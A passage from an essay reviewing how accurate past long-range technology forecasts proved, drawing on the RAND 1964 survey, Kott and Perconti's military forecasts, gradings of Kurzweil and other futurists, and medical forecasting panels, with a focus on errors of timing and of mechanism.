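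The best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to the home, and multiple uses for lasers. The worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation and mining, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence.

For both the laser item and the nuclear-explosives item, the forecasters took an impressive recent device and listed jobs it might do. Judges put the laser item among the best of the hundred and the nuclear-explosives item among the worst, so starting from an existing device does not by itself make a forecast bad. In the communication item, the forecasters predicted what people would be able to do and left the means open with the phrase "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Light pipes (optical fibres)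 did become a large part of how this was done.

### Misses that were late, and misses that were replaced

Neither the RAND researchers nor Albright's judges sorted the failures by cause. The table is a rough attempt to do so for twelve forecasts from the 1964 survey and *The Year 2000*, using outcomes as of 2026. The breeder-reactor forecast, which Muehlhauser quotes, comes from a later page of Kahn and Wiener's book and is not in their list of 100.

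| Forecast | Forecast date | What happened | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses (RAND) | 1994 | Vaccines still target particular diseases | Never happened |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost (RAND) | 1990 | Nobody can do it | Never happened |
| People on Mars (RAND) | By 2000 | Nobody has gone | Never happened |
| Human hibernation for months (Kahn and Wiener) | By 2000 | Nobody can do it | Never happened |
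| Automated translation (RAND) | 1971–75 | Useful general services from the 2000s | Late |
| Machine scoring above 150 on written IQ tests (RAND) | 1990 | Language models reached about this level in the 2020s | Late |
| Cheap, effective missile defence (Kahn and Wiener) | By 2000 | Several armies have interceptors, mostly expensive ones | Late and partial |
| Newspapers printed in the home by facsimile (RAND) | 1990–2010 | Readers get the news on screens | Other means |
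| A universal language arising from automated communication (RAND) | By 2000 | People use translation software, or English | Other means |
| Ocean farms producing a fifth of the world's food (RAND) | About 2000 | Farmers raised yields on land | Other means |
| Fast-breeder reactors widely built (Kahn and Wiener) | 1980s–90s | Utilities built coal, gas and conventional nuclear plants | Other means |
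| Nuclear explosives for excavation and mining (Kahn and Wiener) | By 2000 | Engineers kept using chemical explosives and machines | Other means |

The counts don't show how common each kind of error is, because these misses were chosen for being easy to describe. Some could also be classified differently. Fusion power, which the RAND panel expected to arrive in 1986, is a non-occurrence if the function is defined as "electricity from fusion" and a mechanism error if it is defined as "plentiful electricity".

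The last group doesn't fit the idea of anchoring on current mechanisms very well, apart from the facsimile newspaper, for which the forecasters changed the delivery but kept the printed sheet. Breeder reactors, ocean farms and nuclear excavation were the new technologies of their day, and the forecasters overrated them and underrated the older technologies that kept improving and beat them. The science panel's second questionnaire included a tenfold rise in world farm yields, but the final list left it out and included ocean farming and synthetic protein. Yields rose by much less than ten times, but farmers fed about a billion more people in 2000 than the population panel had expected there to be.

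Omissions are easier to find in the RAND survey because its lists are complete. The automation panel's 25 items include robots as household servants and automated voting, but no general-purpose computer that a family might own. Gordon and Helmer conceded that their study could not hope to uncover spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs and had to concentrate on developments "which can be extrapolated from the present". They asked the panel to start from needs, but seeking agreement favoured things that most members could already picture.

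### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts about 2020 from 1990s publications. Their sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, papers from an Army study project, and a novel by Ralph Peters, then an Army intelligence officer. They excluded forecasts that were too vague to judge or that concerned nuclear, chemical, biological, naval or purely air warfare, which left 81 statements. Ten senior Army scientists each judged the statements within their own expertise, so each statement had between four and ten judges.

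Kott and Perconti judged whether each technology was ready for use by 2020. They counted a statement as true if, by then, anyone in a technologically developed country had built a system and qualified it through tests and demonstrations, offered it for sale, or put it into service, even experimentally. They chose readiness over adoption because armies often buy a new weapon only when a war makes it necessary, and they wanted to grade forecasts of technology separately from forecasts of politics. Their rule therefore doesn't count slow adoption against a forecast, although it is one of the most common reasons technologies arrive late. The rule also doesn't penalize forecasts of technologies that arrived early, since one that was ready in 2001 counts as much as one that was ready in 2019. For example, one of the 81 statements is that multispectral sensors will be available, and satellites had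 carried such sensors since the 1970s.

The forecasters often hedged. In Kott and Perconti's example, technology X may be available by 2020 "if sufficient progress is made in research Z". They reduced such sentences to the claim that X will be available, and they ignored O'Hanlon's long discussion of uncertainties. Removing the caveats makes the test harsher, because a forecaster who thought something only fairly likely is graded as if certain. It also makes it impossible to check whether the forecasters knew which of their claims were shaky.

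Kott and Perconti noticed that a "technology" in these forecasts could be a component, a system or a capability. A component, such as a better infrared detector, is useless to a soldier until someone builds it into something else. A system, such as a drone carrying that detector, is complete, and a soldier operates it. A capability, such as seeing the enemy at night, is something the soldier can now do, and the forecaster need not specify which system makes it possible. In the terms used earlier, a capability is a function, while a component or system is a mechanism.

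The judges assumed that every statement was about a system, which they could identify either by its features or by what it did. Some statements could therefore come true through any mechanism and others only through the one named, and the average combined both kinds. Judges could give partial credit when reality came close to the forecast, but 71 of the 81 statements scored exactly 0 or 1, so at most ten could have earned partial credit for having the right function and a different mechanism.

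The mean score was 0.76. If every statement that scored at least 0.5 counts as correct, 81% were correct. Kott and Perconti also asked whether each statement pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active, which can be true even if the technology never arrives. By that measure, 89% succeeded.

They published in 2018, so they judged the forecasts about two years before the target date. Some systems may have become ready in 2019 or 2020, too late to be counted, and a judge may have credited others that were nearly ready. Neither effect is likely to be large over horizons of 20 to 30 years. A bigger gap is that they did not count technologies that the forecasts missed, which they call perhaps a far more profound limitation. Such omissions matter because a weapon that nobody foresaw can be worse for an army than a predicted one that never arrived.

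The judges also worked for the institution whose future the forecasts described. One of the five sources was the Army's own project on future warfare, whose officers could influence what the Army developed. Such forecasts can help bring about their own success. When a panellist raised the same objection to Gordon and Helmer's study, they firmly denied that publishing the answers could change history. Their denial may be right for a report on weather control, but it is less convincing when a military service forecasts its own equipment.

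### Why the scores run from 14% to 80%

Kott and Perconti compared their result with one other study at a horizon of about thirty years. In 1981, Parente and Anderson-Parente's forecasters predicted that nine of 18 scenarios for mental health care would occur and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the result is better than chance, but not overwhelmingly. The forecasts were about whether each scenario would occur within thirty years, so they contain little information about timing.

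| Forecasts | What counted as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Technology forecasts at 11 years or more (Fye and colleagues) | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| RAND survey, 1964 (Mullins) | Event within 30% of the horizon | 16% |
| 100 innovations, 1967 (Albright) | Average grade of "okay" or better | about 45% |
| The same 100 (Hines) | Clearly occurred by 2000 | 49% |
| Mental health scenarios, 1981 (Parente and Anderson-Parente) | Right about whether it would occur by 2011 | 72% |
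| Military technology, 1990s (Kott and Perconti) | Ready for use by 2020 | 76% |
| Computing and communication items, 1967 (Albright) | Average grade of "okay" or better | about 80% |

The scoring rule accounts for much of the range in scores. Dropping the date test from Mullins's third study would raise its score from 35% to 57%. Hines's score rises from 49% to 74% if forecasts judged "close" count as correct. The RAND survey scored 16% under the time-window rule, but Gordon counted 13 hits and five misses.

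The questions also differ, since Kott and Perconti's forecasters mostly wrote about systems that some laboratory was already working on, while the RAND panels considered gravity control and telepathy. Neither set has a baseline, so no one can say how much of the gap reflects skill. How far to trust a long-range forecast therefore depends on which test better resembles the decision at hand. The 14–16% figures are more relevant to an investor who must be right about the decade, while the 76% figure is more relevant to a research manager who only needs to know what will eventually be possible.

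### Why computing forecasts did better

Like Albright, Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about other technologies. The 38 statements about sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare scored an average of 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. By their test, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if a score of 0.5 counts as correct, and about 3.5% of the time if it doesn't.

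Part of the gap between the physical and information groups comes from contradictory forecasts in the list. O'Hanlon forecast that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, while Peters forecast that one would operate on a gunship. Two statements about lasers conflict in the same way. At least one statement in each pair had to fail, and all four are in the physical group. The information group has a similar conflict over whether networks could carry images on the battlefield. Removing one forced failure per conflict moves the averages only to about 0.68 and 0.89, so the gap remains. The significance test is less reliable, because many of the information statements are variations on one idea, a shared live picture of the battlefield, and tend to succeed or fail together.

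Albright's explanation is that computing and communication were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters could see where the trend was going. This fits the best-rated items on the list, which are mainly about cheaper and wider use of things that existed. It doesn't fit the forecasts of the RAND automation panel, whose members could see much the same trend three years earlier. They expected that by 1990 robots would be collecting refuse and serving in households, and a machine would beat nearly everyone at IQ tests. The falling cost of computing was a good guide to how many computers businesses would buy, but a poor guide to when anybody would work out how to program them to understand language. The trend also does little to explain the 0.94 average of Kott and Perconti's cyber and electronic warfare group, since three of its eight statements are about radio-frequency,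 microwave or electromagnetic-pulse weapons.

The wording of the forecasts may matter as much as the field. In Kott and Perconti's list, at least 12 of the 38 information statements describe what someone or something "will be able to" do, such as a commander seeing every enemy vehicle on a screen. Only three of the 43 physical statements are phrased as abilities. Many of the others specify a design, such as a vehicle running on a hydrogen fuel cell, an aircraft with tilting rotors, or a tank with a three-person crew in the front of the hull. A forecast of an ability can come true through any design that provides the ability, so it ought to succeed more often, as the two-factor formula earlier implies. This pattern is suggestive, but Kott and Perconti rewrote the statements, and some of the ability statements still name a device.

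Information technology may also be easier to prove ready. A working prototype of a sensor or a piece of software costs far less than a new tank, and many such products are sold to civilians, which was enough to pass Kott and Perconti's test. The microwave and pulse weapons may have benefited too, since one demonstration anywhere in the world could establish them. But easier proof cannot be the whole explanation, because Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had materialised, without a readiness test, and computing still led every other field by about 30 points.

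The wording explanation is the most relevant to mechanism errors, and it would be easy to test with scores for individual statements. Kott and Perconti published only averages by category. A grader with the individual scores could compare ability statements with design statements within the physical group, where both concern the same field.

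## Futurists and their books graded one by one

Many of the best-known long-range forecasts come from individual authors who write and lecture about the future for a living. Some of these authors publish scores for their own forecasts, but independent graders have usually given those forecasts much lower scores.

### Luu's scores

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu set out to learn which ways of forecasting had worked. To avoid choosing people already known to be right or wrong, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of notable futurists and kept those with checkable forecasts old enough to grade. Luu graded each claim as written, so two claims joined by "and" both had to be true, and a near miss counted as a miss. Luu left out claims that something "may" happen, because no outcome could refute them.

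| Forecaster | What Luu graded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list of his predictions, most of them for 2009 or 2019 | 4 of 59 (7%) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | The first part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | The opening chapters of *Futurewise* (1998) | 8 of 79 (10%) |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | Nine predictions from 2004 | 4.5 of 9 (50%) |

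Nobody on the Wikipedia list did better than Dixon. Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to score. The physicist Gerard O'Neill made few predictions for dates that had passed, and all of them were wrong.

For contrast, Luu added a few successful forecasters from memory. They were Yegge, who had worked at Amazon and Google; a group of Microsoft executives whose 1990s memos came out in a court case; and the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his bets. Caplan mostly bet against other people's rash claims, which is a good way to win bets but doesn't show which big changes are coming.

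The gap between 10% and 50% therefore compares futurists Luu picked without regard to accuracy with Yegge, whom Luu picked for his accuracy. Yegge's sample is also tiny, and he was mostly predicting five to ten years ahead. Luu acknowledged the risk of bias but noted that Yegge had stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, and that the futurists also did badly at short range. Dixon's list supports the point about short range, since many of his failed claims were for 2005 or earlier. The 50% also depends on strict grading, and Yegge would score seven or eight out of nine if Luu gave credit for getting the direction right.

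### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 115 of his 147 predictions from the 1990s as entirely correct by the end of 2009 and another 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in total. Peter Diamandis, his co-founder at Singularity University, repeated the figure and linked to the Wikipedia list as support. Luu graded that list and got 7%. The two scores cover different sets of predictions, because Kurzweil's tally ended with 2009 and most of the entries on the Wikipedia list are about 2019.

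Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised a grading that is easier to compare with Kurzweil's own. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements. Nine volunteers, each following a different random order, graded as many statements as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their grades, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group of volunteers graded more harshly, with 30% and 57% in the same categories.

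In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports that 52% of the grades were flatly "false", and that negative grades outnumbered positive ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil therefore did clearly worse at twenty years than at ten, and outside graders put him far below his own figure of 86% both times. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had earlier found his predictions surprisingly good, but his own assessment of them very inaccurate.

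Individual predictions show why the same forecaster can get such different marks. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critique by the science journalist John Rennie, quotes Kurzweil's defence that some such displays existed and he had never said they would be common. Luu marked the prediction wrong because pilots were already wearing head-mounted displays in 1999, so a few specialist users in 2009 were not a change. Kurzweil and Luu agreed on the facts but disagreed about how many users a forecaster promises by writing that something will be "used".

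Graders also disagree about how to count a forecast with several parts. Kurzweil expected personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu found that only the book-sized ones had arrived and marked the whole forecast wrong. A grader who scored each size separately would have given Kurzweil a quarter of the credit. Splitting a forecast can also give a forecaster credit for predicting that little would change. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers graded this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which amounts to half credit.

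Some disagreements are about facts. Kurzweil forecast that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be common by 2009, and he later maintained that "many if not most" new semiconductors were three-dimensional. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey projecting that even in 2015 they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest.

Scores seem to depend more on the grading rules than on the facts. Armstrong graded ten randomly chosen predictions by himself and found five true to some extent. Another reader graded the same ten, counting a prediction as true only if every part was right, and put the score at 10–20%.

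### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

People often dismiss long-range arguments about AI on the grounds that those who try to foresee the distant future usually fail. Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, wanted to test that claim. He needed forecasters who hadn't become famous for being right, so he chose the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and used only their nonfiction. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched 475 files, about a third of that nonfiction, and had contractors score the predictions it found. The counts below cover predictions made at least thirty years ahead. The last column is a recalculation that treats every unclear case as a miss.

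| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, ignoring unclear cases | Correct, counting them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Excluding unclear cases, Asimov got 10 of his 21 difficult predictions right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein one of 17. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that cars would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground.

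Karnofsky judged Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious, and called the overall record fine. He had no baseline for that judgment and acknowledged that other readers could reasonably judge differently. The scores also contain little information about timing, because most of the predictions had no date and Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. Only 25 predictions were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated. Of those, 11 were correct, 7 wrong and 7 unclear.

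Luu objected that near misses should count as misses. That would move the scores some way towards the last column, but the exact figures can't be worked out from these counts because Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in one category. Luu also thought that some of the passages Arb had scored as right were not predictions, including a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Even so, Luu agreed that the three writers had done significantly better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list.

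The two disagreed more sharply about Kurzweil, whose record Karnofsky placed between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu correctly argued that the share of all grades that were "true" is not the share of predictions that came true. If each prediction got a "true" from one in eight graders, about 12% of the grades would be "true", but no prediction would have been judged true overall. In the 2019 data, only three of the 105 statements had an average grade close to "true". Other reasonable rules give higher counts, since "true" was the median grade for six statements and the most common grade for 14. Luu also complained that volunteers could skip statements, but 24 of the 34 graded every one, so the gaps can't have changed the totals much.

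Luu's own rule shares a drawback with Mullins's, since an event that comes too late gets the same mark as one that never comes.

### What went wrong in the misses

Luu did not sort the misses by type, but gave enough detail for a rough sorting.

Dixon often extrapolated trends too far. He saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that by 2005 most households in rich countries would have several numbers, and that executives would have far more lines at home than they had at work. He was roughly right about the cost, but people who wanted to be reachable bought mobile phones instead. Dixon had also forecast that mobile phones would be used in most places where people then used landlines, but he did not connect this to his forecast about home lines.

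In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that the annual rise was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that much of the worldwide gain came from countries catching up with the longest-lived ones.

Kaku made an error of mechanism when he forecast that the age of silicon would end around 2020 and that further progress in computing would require optical, molecular, DNA or quantum computers. Progress slowed well before 2020, but engineers kept improving silicon chips. Kaku also thought that making features smaller than 100 nanometres would require X-rays or electron beams instead of ultraviolet light. Luu graded this forecast as wrong because manufacturers make today's smallest chips with extreme ultraviolet. That seems a little harsh, since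 extreme ultraviolet borders on X-rays and engineers first called the method soft X-ray lithography. Kurzweil made the same mistake about silicon when he expected carbon nanotubes to be the dominant material for computing by 2019.

O'Neill's dates were far too early. In 1981 he wrote that by about 2010 there would be many space colonies, with more under construction every year, and that a fleet of 1990s reusable vehicles could carry several hundred million people a year to space and back. He had noticed that earlier futurists underrated spaceflight, and he overcorrected just as progress slowed. O'Neill also argued that a forecaster can foresee a change without knowing its mechanism. He thought someone could have predicted the car before anybody invented the internal combustion engine, because a steam engine would have been good enough. This is a good argument for forecasting what a technology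 will do rather than how it will work, but it didn't help with colonies, because none had been built by any mechanism.

Forecasts sometimes wrongly assume an old mechanism. Dixon expected electronic books to replace printed ones and imagined each as a bound volume with "more than a hundred paper-thin electronic pages", but one screen turned out to be enough. This is the clearest case in Luu's material of anchoring on a current mechanism, though the error concerns the device's form more than how it works.

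Some of the forecasts Luu marked correct also rested on faulty reasoning. Dixon forecast flat-rate phone calls to anywhere in the world, and Luu marked this correct because people can now call anywhere through internet apps. Dixon's reason was that calls would become so cheap that measuring their length and distance would cost more than it was worth. But call records take up very little data, and Luu's phone company still keeps them. Luu gave credit in such cases but noted that a stricter grader, who held forecasters to their stated reasons, would have scored them below 10%.

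### Following the curve

Luu thinks Kurzweil failed because he looked at the shape of a curve and ignored what produced it. Around 2000, Kurzweil forecast that the growth rate of computing performance would itself keep growing. According to Luu, Kurzweil drew his curve through the recent history of silicon chips and one much older point from before silicon, which bent the line upwards. Engineers at the time knew that chipmakers were beating their own targets with methods that would not last, and that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Undergraduate courses taught this, but Kurzweil's method gave him no reason to look for it.

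By contrast, the Microsoft memos impressed Luu because they showed an understanding of how the parts of the industry fitted together. They predicted that the web browser would become a platform for other software, more important than any operating system, and described how Microsoft could lose control of the internet as a result. Luu found that Yegge also knew his subject in detail, and concluded that forecasters do badly on topics they know only at "cocktail party" level.

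In Luu's sample, the people who best understood the mechanisms of their day made the best forecasts, which would be surprising if the main fault in forecasting were too much attention to them. The worst misses came from people who expected current devices to be replaced sooner than they were, or who never asked how anything worked.

This evidence is modest. Luu chose the well-informed forecasters because they had been right. Luu points out that Steve Ballmer, who became Microsoft's chief executive, had equally good information but said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant market share. In Wise's much larger sample, subject expertise was not associated with accuracy. Kaku paid more attention to mechanism than most futurists did, and took the physical limits of chipmaking seriously when others assumed endless growth. He still scored 3%, partly because he was so sure of what would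 come next.

Kurzweil's record has also improved since the date he was graded on. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that his forecasts about software had held up much better than those about hardware and biology, with speech recognition and everyday machine translation arriving only in the previous few years. Kurzweil had also written that massively parallel neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, although he paired them with genetic algorithms, which did not become nearly as important. Computers that make art and music, which Luu marked as not even close in 2019, are now ordinary. These look like timing errors by a forecaster who followed a curve and named roughly the right mechanism.

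Armstrong suggested a way to test this. If Kurzweil's predictions are ten years too early, his list for 2019 should look right in 2029. If change takes twice as long as he expects, it should look right in 2039. His nanotube predictions will probably be wrong either way. Luu criticizes a particular careless use of curve-following, so formal tests of trend extrapolation are a better guide to the method.

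### A scenario for 2025

Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines published *2025: Scenarios of US and Global Society Reshaped by Science and Technology* in 1996. They opened with 83 statements they thought very likely to be true in 2025 and 23 they thought less likely, and then described that world in detail. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, Hines reports that around 2010 he graded the book's forecasts. He scored 66% as correct, 22% as essentially correct and 12% as partly correct or wrong. These figures are close to the ones Kurzweil gave himself. Like Kurzweil, Hines was grading his own work, and he did so about fifteen years before 2025.

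Skran (2025), writing for the National Space Society, an advocacy group for space settlement, reviewed the chapter on space at the end of 2025. The chapter gave dates of 2013 for the International Space Station, 2017 for a space plane, 2020 for a Moon base and 2024 for a crewed expedition to Phobos, a moon of Mars. The station was finished in 2011, and the other three have not happened. (The US military flies a small uncrewed space plane, but it launches on an ordinary rocket.) Skran attributed the misses to the familiar mistake of assuming that a big government programme's budget will keep growing.

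The forecast of rocket launches was close on the total for 2025 but wrong about how launches would grow. Its curve rose from about 100 launches a year in 1995 to about 250 in 2025. The real total for 2025 was about 300, according to a chart that Skran had ChatGPT draw. A grader who checked only the last year would call that a good forecast. But the curve rose fast in the 2000s and then levelled off, while the real number stayed roughly flat until 2020 and then shot up.

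They were also wrong about how it would happen. They wrote that single-stage rockets, which reach orbit without dropping any part on the way, had been the main kind since 2000. Engineers spent billions of dollars on that idea before giving it up. Most of the recent growth came from China and from SpaceX, which made the older two-stage design cheaper by landing and reusing the first stage. Skran thinks enthusiasm for space planes and single-stage rockets kept two generations of engineers from seeing this solution. The Space Shuttle may be partly to blame for that enthusiasm, but the forecasters' main error, which Kaku also made about silicon, was to dismiss a mechanism that could still be improved a lot.

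In a connected scenario, one wrong assumption can make several forecasts fail, a further weakness that a list of separate forecasts can avoid. Coates, Mahaffie and Hines assumed that international institutions would grow stronger, which seemed reasonable a few years after the Cold War. From this they predicted a United Nations space agency in 2002, a treaty banning space weapons in 2007 and Chinese participation in the space station, none of which happened. They correctly forecast other developments that did not depend on this assumption, including the growth of commercial spaceflight and the use of lasers to link satellites. They left out the huge fleets of low-orbit communications satellites and did not list India among the leading space powers.

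Skran reviewed one chapter and gave no overall score, so we can't tell from the review whether Hines's 66% was too generous. The review does fit the impression in *Futurism's Track Record*, based on reading many old forecasts, that futurists are fairly good at seeing what will be technically possible, often predict it too early, and are poor at telling which working inventions will make commercial sense.

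### Famous hits and famous denials

Luu points out that a forecaster who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right has 20 successes to advertise. The same problem affects stories about experts who denied that something was possible. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, both argue from a few such stories that nobody should trust a confident denial. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterwards. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and by the end of 1942 he was running the first reactor. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

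These cases are weaker evidence than they first appear, and Ord gives several of the reasons in footnotes. Szilard was reacting to a report of Rutherford's remark, so the timing was not a coincidence, and Rutherford may have been playing down a danger he privately took seriously. Fermi said that by "remote possibility" he meant ten per cent, so he may have misled his listeners without being badly wrong. We know of Wright's forecast from his own recollection, in 1908, of a private remark.

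Even if all these denials were as bad as they sound, they would not show how often experts make such mistakes. Someone looking for spectacular failures could find a handful whether experts were wrong 1% or 99% of the time. The stories rule out the view that a confident expert is always right, which is part of what Ord and Yudkowsky wanted to establish. They may also put a lower limit on the rate of surprise. If there have been only about a hundred really important technologies, and powered flight and nuclear weapons each surprised almost everyone, then such surprises happen at least 2% of the time. Estimating the actual rate would require choosing a sample before looking at the outcomes. Luu came closer to this than most by starting from Wikipedia's list, although people generally get onto that list by making forecasts that others want to read.

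## Studies that test whether forecasters had the right mechanism

When a forecast fails, graders seldom check whether people got the predicted result another way. Two groups of researchers came close to doing so with medical forecasts, where a named device can be compared with what doctors ended up using.

### Medical innovations forecast for 2021

In 2001 researchers convened panels of clinicians and scientists to forecast breakthroughs in the care of older people, using a method they had developed for the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for that age group. Each panel began with a literature search and its members' suggestions, met for a day to discuss every candidate breakthrough, and rated the chance that each would be in widespread clinical use within twenty years. The median rating became the panel's forecast. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of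 a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, checked the forecasts of the panels on Alzheimer's disease and cardiovascular disease, but lacked the resources to check those of a third panel, on cancer and the biology of ageing.

In 2017 and 2018, new panels that deliberately included some of the 2001 members graded each forecast at home and again after a discussion. A forecast was "close to correct" if the innovation had seemed probable and had happened or was on track. It earned the same grade if the innovation had seemed improbable and still looked unlikely by 2021, provided that research on it continued. "Directionally correct" covered forecasts that were partly right, such as when an innovation arrived with a smaller effect than expected. "Not correct" meant that the innovation had turned out to be a dead end.

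The judges put 15 of the 17 forecasts in the first two categories. Most of those 15 are forecasts that something would probably not happen:

| Chance the 2001 panel gave | Forecasts | Close to correct | Directionally correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Under 50% | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

(The text and the table in the paper disagree about one of the forecasts in the top row. These counts follow the table.)

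When the panels gave an innovation at least a 50% chance, they were right three times out of five. The other twelve forecasts could hardly fail under these rules. The Alzheimer's panel gave its five candidates chances of 30% or 40%, none of them arrived, and the judges counted all five forecasts as successes. If the panel's probabilities had been accurate and the five outcomes independent, the chance of at least one arriving would have been about 89%. A panel that gave each candidate a 5% chance would have been much more accurate and could have received the same grades.

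The panels were less optimistic than some of their contemporaries. In 2000, a group of cardiologists predicted that replacement hearts, mechanical or from pigs, would be commonplace by 2009, but the 2001 panel gave animal transplants a 1–3% chance by 2021. The panel also gave therapeutic angiogenesis (growing new blood vessels) a 10% chance of replacing operations that restore blood flow to the heart, although the title of a 2000 article had called it a breakthrough.

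### Certain of the wrong scanner

To look for narrowed heart arteries, a doctor can thread a thin tube (a catheter) through a blood vessel to the heart, inject dye and take X-rays. Magnetic resonance angiography images the arteries with an MRI scanner and needs no catheter. The 2001 panel rated it 100% likely to replace the X-ray procedure. No other forecast in the study got more than 75%.

The judges marked the forecast "not correct", but added that the broader idea of replacing the catheter with non-invasive imaging was directionally correct, because some specialist hospitals already worked that way. Shekelle and Goldman identify the successful method as single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT), in which a camera follows a radioactive tracer through the body. Non-invasive imaging had therefore replaced the catheter in some hospitals, but by a different mechanism from the one forecast.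 It was also behind schedule, since the panel had expected widespread use by then.

SPECT is a puzzling choice of winner because it shows how much blood reaches the heart muscle, not the arteries themselves, and cardiologists were already using it in 2001. CT angiography, which uses X-rays and an injected dye, is now the usual way to picture the arteries without a catheter. If SPECT is the winner, the panel passed over an established method for a newer one, much as Kaku passed over silicon. If CT is the winner, the panel overlooked a competitor whose scanners were only then becoming fast enough to capture a beating heart. In either case, the panel erred by being too attached to a promising candidate of its day, not by assuming that doctors would keep using the methods they already had.

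The panel seems to have been thinking of the function, since the paper's list of topics from 2001 includes "noninvasive imaging to replace coronary angiography", but the only method it rated for that purpose was MRI. A rating of 100% is justified only if the function is certain to arrive and no other method can provide it first, and the panel had little reason to be sure that no other method could.

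The other forecast marked "not correct" may be a similar case, although Shekelle and Goldman do not treat it as one. The panel gave pacemakers and defibrillators a 50% chance of being widely used to control atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It gave only a 20% chance to catheter ablation, in which a doctor destroys small areas of heart tissue that trigger or sustain the rhythm. Ablation is now a routine treatment. If so, the panel predicted the right function but the wrong device in both of the study's outright failures.

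That is suggestive, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate. Of the twelve cardiovascular forecasts, about eight name a particular device or procedure, and four are broader, such as better disease prevention. Both failures are among the eight, but that would happen 42% of the time if the two failures were distributed at random across the twelve forecasts.

### Innovations the panels missed

Shekelle and Goldman asked their judges what the 2001 panels had failed to foresee, whereas Kott and Perconti did not count omissions. The judges named three innovations: brain scans that show the amyloid plaques and tau tangles of Alzheimer's disease in living patients, heart valve replacement through a catheter instead of by opening the chest, and cardiac resynchronisation, in which a pacemaker makes the two sides of a failing heart beat together.

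The number of omissions depends on the voting rule. The cardiovascular judges proposed eleven and kept only those that won two-thirds of the vote. Drug-coated stents and new oral anticoagulants, both now in wide use, did not get enough votes. With a lower threshold, the total could have been as high as twelve.

Shekelle and Goldman suspect that the panels lacked the right experts. The Alzheimer's panel had no imaging expert, and the cardiovascular panel had no interventional cardiologist, who works through catheters. They also could not find any article from 1999 to 2001 that predicted the brain scans or the new valve procedure.

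The Alzheimer's panel's failure to list brain scans could also count as a mechanism error. The panel had considered better ways of identifying people at risk, but only through genetic profiling or metabolic analysis. Imaging, which it had not listed, let doctors see the disease in living patients. The judges counted the low rating of genetic and metabolic tests as a success and recorded imaging as a separate omission. A grader who started from the function "detect the disease early" might have recorded a single error of mechanism instead. The classification is debatable because identifying people at risk is not quite the same function as detecting plaques.

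### Verbs and objects

Engineers use a formal technique called functional analysis to describe what a device does without saying how it does it. In its classical form, each function is a verb plus an object, and the object is a flow of material, energy or signal. *Functional technology foresight* (Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the technique with a drinking glass. The glass's main function is to contain liquid, as a barrel does, but it also limits the liquid to a mouthful or two so that a person can lift it easily. Four secondary functions separate a good glass from a bad one: standing stably, being easy to grasp, fitting the hand and lips, and guiding the liquid into the mouth.

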